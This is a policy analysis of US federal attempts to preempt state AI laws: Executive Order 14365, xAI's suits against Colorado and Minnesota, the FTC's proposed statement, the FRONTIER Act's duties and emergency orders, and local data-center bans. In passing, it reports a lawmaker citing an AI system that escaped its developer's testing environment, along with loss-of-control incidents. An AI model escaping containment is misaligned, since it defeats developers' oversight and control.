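Congress declined in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, so President Trump turned to his existing executive powers. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, withhold some grants from them, and look for federal rules that might displace those laws. The Justice Department has since sided with the AI company xAI in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota. Neither trial judge has found the state's law invalid, but Colorado has rewritten its law.

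### The order and the case for one standard

In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump argues that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, which its companies cannot win under "cumbersome regulation". He objects that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business outside their borders. He also says some laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. He wants Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and tells agencies to act against the most burdensome state laws until it does.

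Some Democrats share the worry about a patchwork. When he signed the 2024 law, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado warned that differing state rules could hamper innovation. But a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the ten-year ban that Congress considered in 2025, arguing that states had acted on real harms from AI while Congress had not.

The patchwork argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which covered many businesses that only use AI, than against the three states' frontier laws. Those laws are nearly identical and put most of their duties on large developers.

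| Tool | Agency | Legal basis | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against states | Justice Department | The Constitution and existing federal rules | Task force by January 10, 2026 |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department | Advisory powers over telecommunications policy | March 11, 2026 |
| Condition on broadband money | Commerce Department | A 2021 broadband statute | March 11, 2026 |
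| Conditions on other grants | All agencies | Their discretion over grants | None |
| National disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | None named | Start within 90 days of the list |
| Statement on deceptive AI outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC Act | March 11, 2026 |

### Why the order cannot preempt state law

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The President can use one to change the rights of states or companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives him that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Trump's order names no statute that lets him suspend state AI laws, and it tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". California's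 SB 53 therefore remained binding after he signed the order.

A federal agency's rule can preempt state law, as the car-safety standard did in *Geier*, but only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to bar states from regulating how broadband companies treat internet traffic, because the FCC had just decided that it lacked authority to regulate this itself.

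That decision is a problem for the order's plan for AI disclosure. The order tells the FCC to consider a national reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, which could displace much of what the three frontier laws require. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is not communication by wire or radio. Since 2024, courts have also had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

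### The list and the grant conditions

The Commerce Department's list was supposed to identify state laws that conflict with the order's policy. It had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. A state law on the list would remain valid, but the FCC's 90 days start when Commerce publishes the list, and the broadband condition applies to the states named in it. Commerce had still not published the list in May 2026, two months after the deadline, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

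The broadband money comes from a roughly $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order would make listed states ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks.

The federal government often uses grants to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. It said such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant, and not be coercive. In 2012, the Court held that Congress had been coercive when it threatened to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money unless the state expanded the program.

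Losing leftover broadband money would probably not count as coercion, but the condition is only weakly related to broadband. Apparently to meet this objection, the order requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects. It is hard to see how a safety framework for frontier models would interfere with laying cable in a rural county. More fundamentally, *Dole* concerned a condition that Congress had written. An agency can add conditions only where a statute allows it, and Congress passed the broadband law before any state had a frontier AI law.

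The order also directs every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state with an AI law could get the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts. This may be the order's most practical tool, because it can stop enforcement without a court deciding whether the law is valid. A state that refuses to sign can sue, but it may have to do without the money in the meantime.

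### State laws with effects in other states

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo creating the task force, repeats the order's grounds for suing states. One ground is that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. This is unpromising because few federal regulations deal with AI models and, under *Isla Petroleum*, the absence of a federal rule does not preempt state law. Another ground is that state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce".

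The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts infer that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has done nothing. The doctrine mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

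Companies used to argue that states could not pass laws whose practical effect was to control business elsewhere. Pork producers made this argument against a California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so the law mostly affected farms outside California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), every justice rejected the argument that such effects alone invalidate a law. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws influence what companies do in other states. The producers also lost their claim under *Pike*, which lets judges weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. That vote was 5 to 4, and the majority disagreed about why the claim failed, but most of the justices still thought judges could do this weighing.

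In a footnote, the *Ross* Court distinguished the state laws it was protecting from those that directly control deals made elsewhere by people with no ties to the state. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado relies on this footnote. Colorado's 2024 law covered important decisions about any Colorado resident, wherever those decisions were made. If a resident visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used xAI's model, Grok, to make a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado. The complaint cites a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against Minnesota's regulation of precious-metal dealers because it covered sales to Minnesotans anywhere in the world.

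The clinic example is a good argument against applying the law to that clinic but a weaker one against the whole law, because xAI also told the court that it had many registered users in Colorado and sold Grok to businesses there.

The dormant Commerce Clause is probably a bigger threat to New York's and Illinois's frontier laws than to California's. According to xAI's complaint, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so California is largely regulating in-state companies. But even in a challenge to New York's or Illinois's law, a developer would need to show more than that one state's rules forced it to change its practices everywhere. A judge hearing a *Pike* challenge to the Illinois audits would have to weigh their cost against a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, and that reduction is very hard to measure.

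### The suits against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the 2024 law was due to take effect. It brought six constitutional claims. Besides the commerce arguments, it said that the law was too vague, that it denied people equal protection, and that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to change what Grok says. Each violation could cost $20,000.

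xAI's main target was the definition of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined it as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, but made an exception for using AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was telling developers which kinds of discrimination to avoid and which to allow. The word "unlawful" helps Colorado's side, because it suggests that the law targeted discrimination that was already illegal. The exception is harder to defend.

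The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the law violated equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that it certifies as important.

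The equal protection claim made it easy for the department to enter the case, but such a claim would be of little use against the frontier laws, which do not regulate discrimination. The department did not base its case on preemption, the ground that would matter most for other states.

Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the parties' joint request to pause the case. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) stops Weiser from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and protects companies from later penalties for violations before then. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Chung did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

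A replacement bill appeared on May 1, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, and Polis signed it on May 14. It removed the duties at the center of xAI's complaint, which made many of the company's claims moot, as the National Law Review notes. The case is still open, but xAI does not have to ask for an injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law. The Colorado Attorney General's Office proposed draft rules in August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated in mid-November 2026, shows no injunction request, amended complaint or ruling on the law. Even if the replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, Weiser cannot enforce it while the April order remains in place.

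### Free speech claims in Minnesota and California

In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for "nudification", which means creating realistic images of intimate body parts that were not in the original picture. The company argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law. The judge did not assess the free speech claim, but found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI appealed the same day.

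xAI's case against California may matter more for AI safety than its Colorado case. The company argues that a California law requiring transparency about generative AI violates the First Amendment, and the case is now before the federal appeals court that covers the state. Courts usually scrutinize laws that compel speech closely, but they are more lenient when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that this leniency applies only to misleading advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, argued in a brief in the California case that it should extend to accurate information about commercial products.

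A broad win for xAI there would endanger the frontier laws, because nearly everything they require is disclosure. A duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk would be easier to attack than a duty to report that a model's weights were stolen, because the assessment involves prediction and judgment, while the theft report looks purely factual.

### The FTC's theory

The FTC was nearly four months late with the statement that the order demanded. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dated July 1, starts from the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices. The agency reasons that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers the system toward another goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. In its announcement, the FTC said that a law like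 Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

If a company adjusts its hiring software to satisfy a state discrimination law, and employers assume the software ranks applicants only by merit, the company may have deceived them under the FTC's theory. But the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by truthfully explaining what its model is designed to do, so a company that tells employers about the adjustment can obey both laws. The FTC would then have to show that the state law frustrates Congress's purpose, which is difficult because Congress said nothing about how accurate a product must be when it banned deceptive practices in 1938.

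The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) added that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agreed with the FTC that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues goals they would not expect, but thought other parts of the proposal departed from the agency's usual approach to deception.

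Comments on the policy statement closed on July 31, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not have the force of a rule. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The theory also does not fit the frontier laws, which do not require companies to change their models' answers.

The FTC's main example was also out of date. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law. The proposal referred to the state's "recently revised" act, but the revision had removed the provision the administration objected to, a duty to prevent discrimination.

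### Whether pressure changed state law

Colorado is the best evidence that the administration can change state law without winning in court. The order singled out Colorado's law, and the replacement bill appeared one week after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. The parties had cited the possibility that legislators would change the law when they asked for the stay.

Colorado's leaders already wanted to change the state's AI law before Trump returned to office. Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor announced in June 2024 that they would revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay the law until 2027, and that August Weiser called it "really problematic". Colorado might well have weakened the law without any federal pressure.

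The lawsuit probably affected the timing more. When xAI sued, the session had about five weeks left, and no one had introduced a bill to amend the law. The threat of a trial against both xAI and the federal government gave legislators a reason to act quickly, but so did the June 30 deadline.

Other states were less cautious. Minnesota passed its nudification ban in spring 2026. Five days after the FTC issued its proposal, Illinois enacted a requirement for outside audits, the strictest requirement in any of the frontier laws. New York weakened its RAISE Act, but reporting on the negotiations points to the technology industry and the governor's own objections as the causes. The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, which would be much harder to detect.

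## What the bills in Congress would displace

Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute, which the President cannot do by executive order. The proposals have become narrower since 2025. The first would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI. The main House bill of 2026 covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are also the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, so those laws are at risk under every proposal except a federal floor. None had become law by early December 2026.

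### The 2025 moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It exempted laws "facilitating" AI, so a state could have made it easier for hospitals to use AI but not harder. It also exempted generally applicable laws. The moratorium included no federal safety rules, and the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing."

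According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, the Senate tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue, and a condition on grants had a better chance of meeting that test. A state could in principle have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. Negotiators then tried a five-year version that would have spared child safety laws that did not unduly burden AI. That deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed late that year.

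### Why a bare ban is legally exposed

The House version also had a constitutional weakness under *Murphy v. NCAA*, a sports betting case. The federal statute in that case did not make sports betting a federal crime, and New Jersey had repealed parts of its own ban. The Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order a state to keep a law, just as it cannot order a state to pass one. The Court reasoned in part that Congress should enact a prohibition itself so that voters know whom to blame.

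The Court held that a valid preemption clause must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors rather than states. Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers AI models that companies sell nationwide, so the second condition is harder for a moratorium to meet.

Defenders of the moratorium could argue that it gave AI companies a right to operate free of state rules, like the airline law that the Court defended in *Murphy*. But airlines remained subject to a federal scheme, while the House moratorium contained no federal rules for AI developers. A court would have had to decide whether such a right is enough for valid preemption without federal rules. The Senate's broadband version largely avoided this problem because states could refuse the money, but it would have had to meet the Court's limits on grant conditions.

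The later bills include federal duties for developers, which make a preemption clause much safer. These duties also make the clause easier to defend politically, since members of Congress can say they are replacing state protections rather than abolishing them.

### The White House framework and the June draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress to replace differing state AI laws with a more uniform federal approach. The framework imposed no duties on anyone, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while lawmakers from states with leading AI laws criticized it. Republican states had passed AI laws too, so the proposal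 also put the administration in conflict with some of its allies.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first detailed bipartisan bargain. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need this kind of deal.

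Section 121 of the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after deployment, such as how companies offer or use AI.

In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Twice a year, a licensed outside organization would check their compliance and judge whether their protections were adequate. Violations could cost $1 million a day, and the law would protect employees who reported them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the federal center running much of this system would also lose its powers after three years.

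A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. It also said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft's main safety duties do not appear to include a federal equivalent, so this part of the preemption would be more open to a challenge under *Murphy* than the rest.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

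On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a shorter bill based on the draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier must meet its own duties and those of the tiers below it. The money thresholds cover the previous three years and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
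|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a yearly compliance auditor; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its protections continuously |

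The spending test would cover a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $60 million. The state laws would not treat that company as large, because their revenue threshold is $500 million.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states leave most of the content to the companies. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. That could cover incidents like the "rogue" hacks that California's SB 53 missed. The reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could request them, and Congress would get anonymized totals each year.

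State attorneys general could also sue companies under the federal rules, though a later suit by the U.S. Attorney General would put theirs on hold. States would lose much of their power to write rules in this field but keep a role in enforcing the federal ones.

### Licensed verifiers

The yearly auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's other protections were good enough. Verifiers would have to show the Under Secretary that they were independent of the AI industry. They would see unredacted records and report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the government at the same time.

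They would measure companies against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 deaths = 100 expected deaths

The verifier would have to decide whether the model's benefits outweighed that figure. Nobody can reliably measure a probability that small, and estimates of a model's benefits may be just as uncertain. A very useful model could also pass despite posing a risk that many people would reject.

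A company that fails this test does not automatically break the law. It must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about each recommended correction, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The penalties for this part of the bill apply to failures such as denying the verifier access or misrepresenting facts, but not to a poor assessment. The company would still have to publish a redacted version of the report. Much of the pressure would therefore come from publicity, as it did with fracking disclosure.

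### Emergency orders

A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

The first step is a provisional order, which normally lasts up to 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. It can then demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

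Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. The bill would also limit federal power by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

None of the three frontier laws gives a state a power to stop a dangerous model comparable to the one in the FRONTIER Act. This is the strongest argument that the Act offers something substantial in return for preemption.

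### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification related to that risk, and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date.

Its savings clauses protect four kinds of state law:

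- Generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.
- Rules for people and businesses that deploy or use AI, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release.
- Laws that protect minors from harms caused by AI.
- Rules on how state governments buy and use AI.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at state laws like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law on training data summaries would probably survive because it is not about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, since section 9 covers disclosure by developers rather than by their employees.

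A direct safety standard might survive too. Before its amendments, the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a ban does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, though a court could still find that it conflicted with the federal scheme. If such a ban survived, section 9 would have an odd result because it preempts by subject: it would displace a duty to publish a safety plan but leave room for a stricter rule on safety itself.

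Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that time, companies could have no enforceable duty to have a framework. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

The bill also displaces some state law outside section 9. It makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for federal claims over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. A victim could not sue a verifier for negligence, and section 9's protection for generally applicable laws would not help, because it limits only section 9. Fear of such lawsuits might keep qualified firms from becoming verifiers, but immunity removes one of the main reasons for them to be careful.

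### A federal floor

In November 2026 Trahan proposed a federal floor. In July, Trahan had instead praised the FRONTIER Act for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Center for American Progress had urged Congress to adopt a floor a year earlier.

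If Congress kept the FRONTIER Act's duties but let states set stricter ones, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline. A state could still require reports within 24 hours, so companies would not get the single national standard that many of them want.

Congress would have to write the floor carefully, because in *Geier* the Supreme Court found a stricter state rule impliedly preempted even though the federal statute had a savings clause. Expressly protecting stricter state rules, even where the federal government had chosen to leave companies some flexibility, would make that outcome less likely.

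### Five laws under four texts

The table applies each text to four real or typical state laws and one invented law. The moratorium column uses the House's ten-year version. The last column assumes a floor with the FRONTIER Act's duties and a savings clause for stricter state rules.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's published safety framework | Barred | Probably barred; "development" | Probably barred; "new" | Kept where at least as strict |
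| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Barred | Probably barred; "development" | Uncertain; "new" | Kept where at least as strict |
| Chatbot law protecting minors | Barred unless "generally applicable" | Probably kept; "development" | Kept | Kept |
| Colorado's notice law for automated decisions | Barred | Probably kept; "development" | Probably kept | Kept |
| Invented license required before a frontier model's release | Barred | Uncertain; "development" | Barred if it concerns catastrophic risk | Uncertain; may conflict with federal scheme |

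The phrase "generally applicable" matters most for the chatbot law. A state law that forbids only chatbots to send sexual messages to children singles out AI, so it is much less likely to survive the moratorium than one that forbids every online service to do so. Broadening Colorado's law would not easily save it, because it is specifically about automated decisions, which the moratorium named.

How much state law the June draft would displace depends on where "development" ends. A safety framework covers how a company tests a model during development, but also how it decides whether to release the model and how it uses the model internally. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, while Trahan's office said that it would federalize them. Trahan's office is the better guide to the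 sponsors' intent, but a court would start with the text.

The same word creates doubt about the chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a rule on how companies offer chatbots would be easier to defend than one that forced them to change how they train or design a model. If a state tells a company to block certain conversations with children, the company might be able to comply by adding a filter to the finished product. If only retraining would work, the company could argue that the state was regulating development. Colorado's duty to notify people is safer, but any duty on developers to prepare documentation before release would be harder to classify.

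It is unclear whether the draft would preempt the hypothetical license, because release falls between development and deployment. The company could argue that the state was controlling which models it may build. The state could answer that the company was free to build any model and needed permission only to distribute it. The FRONTIER Act mostly removes this doubt by barring states from requiring approval "as a condition of" release, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk.

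The word "new" in the FRONTIER Act is ambiguous. It could mean duties that states create after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive because California passed it in 2025. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could enforce a matching duty but not an additional one. The Illinois audit could survive on either reading, since Illinois enacted it in July 2026 and the bill contains a very similar yearly audit. The sponsors seem to have meant neither, since they say in their summary that they were aiming at existing laws. The bill bans enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which supports the sponsors' interpretation.

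A court might still hesitate to hold that existing state laws are preempted. Justice Scalia's opinion in *Isla Petroleum* rejected preemption based on what members of Congress wanted but did not enact, and judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law. Deleting "new" from the text would largely resolve the question in the sponsors' favor. If Congress instead wants to protect existing state laws, it could name them in a savings clause.

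Under a federal floor, the license would be the hardest case. A state could call the license a stricter safety rule, but refusing one might block a model that the federal government had decided not to restrict. A company would argue that this frustrated Congress's purpose, and the result would depend on how broadly Congress had written the savings clause.

### Who supports which bargain

Companies want one standard but object to some of the duties that would come with it. Roll Call reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it thought could expose trade secrets.

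Several safety and consumer groups opposed the draft because it would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn today's state floor into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but wanted states to keep the power to pass their own safeguards. Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

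The Institute for Law & AI said that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act preempts state law on fewer subjects than the draft does, and it gives the federal government a strong power to issue emergency orders. But its preemption would be permanent, so a state that disliked the federal rules could not simply wait three years.

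Both parties are divided. In June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause from the draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would leave states unable to respond while AI advanced quickly. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that congressional Democrats are split between compromising with Republicans and pursuing more sweeping regulation.

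Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argued for safety as well as uniformity. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted legislation that could pass Congress and win the President's signature.

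*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes September talks on a separate deal among Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would have required developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. It would also have overridden state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so it was impossible to tell which ones. They still disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

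### What the elections changed

Congress did not act on AI safety before the November 2026 elections. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won control of both chambers and take over in January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In June, Axios expected a Democratic House to work from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Some Democrats had already begun preparing alternatives. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a plan on catastrophic risk from the top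 Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a House draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

Public opinion gives Congress a reason to act. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The result does not show whether they want federal rules to replace state ones. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, read the election as support for guardrails and argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

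The elections made a bare moratorium much less likely, but Democrats who want strong federal rules may still have to offer some preemption to get them. President Trump wants a single national standard and can veto any bill, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences among state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

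Delay in Congress favors the states because New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will already be complying with them while the new Congress debates whether to displace them.

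## Local bans on data centers and the states that forbid them

The bills in Congress deal with AI models, but much of the local opposition to AI is to data centers, the buildings where those models run. By October 2026, several hundred towns, cities and counties had paused or banned building them. West Virginia overrides such limits for projects it certifies, much as Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban. Other states, including Texas, have halted projects themselves.

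### What the neighbors notice

A developer has proposed a data center near Massena, in northern New York, that would draw 635 megawatts, about as much electricity as half a million American homes. The smallest of its three buildings would be about twice the size of the nearest Walmart, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), and residents worry about noise and exhaust from its 316 diesel generators. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes a project in Box Elder County, Utah, that would cover 40,000 acres. It adds that data centers can raise local electricity rates and, because most use water for cooling, strain water supplies.

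Data centers also pay local taxes and bring construction jobs, and 38 states offer them tax incentives. As with drilling, a state can welcome the investment while a few places live with the noise. MultiState reports that people do not strongly oppose data centers in general, but that most would oppose one within three miles of their home.

### How many places have acted

Counts of local restrictions differ widely because researchers count different things. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports a National League of Cities count of at least 76 local governments that have tried moratoriums, including some whose attempts failed. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites more than 530 local laws, including some that only restrict construction.

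The best recent figures are from October 2026. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports more than 300 local pauses. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) counts nearly 500 communities, including those with permanent bans. The higher number is plausible because local governments adopted 173 pauses in June 2026 alone, compared with 8 in June 2025.

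*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most of these measures give officials time to write standards. They typically last 6 to 12 months, far less than the five-year fracking pause that courts struck down in Fort Collins. Permanent bans are less common, though *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (McGuireWoods, 2026) reports that 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved one.

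Many pauses would be easy to challenge. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) examined 348 texts, some of them about solar, wind or battery projects. It found that 59% did not define what they were pausing and that fewer than a quarter contained the findings of fact that courts expect. But even a short pause can be enough to stop a project. After Howell Township, Michigan, adopted a six-month pause, the developer of a billion-dollar data center withdrew its proposal.

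### The $64 billion and $156 billion figures

Both widely quoted estimates of blocked or delayed investment come from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition. The smaller one appears in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers 28 states over about two years up to March 2025. The researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They counted $18 billion in blocked projects, which officials had refused or developers had withdrawn in response to opposition, and $46 billion in delayed projects, whose developers were still seeking approval.

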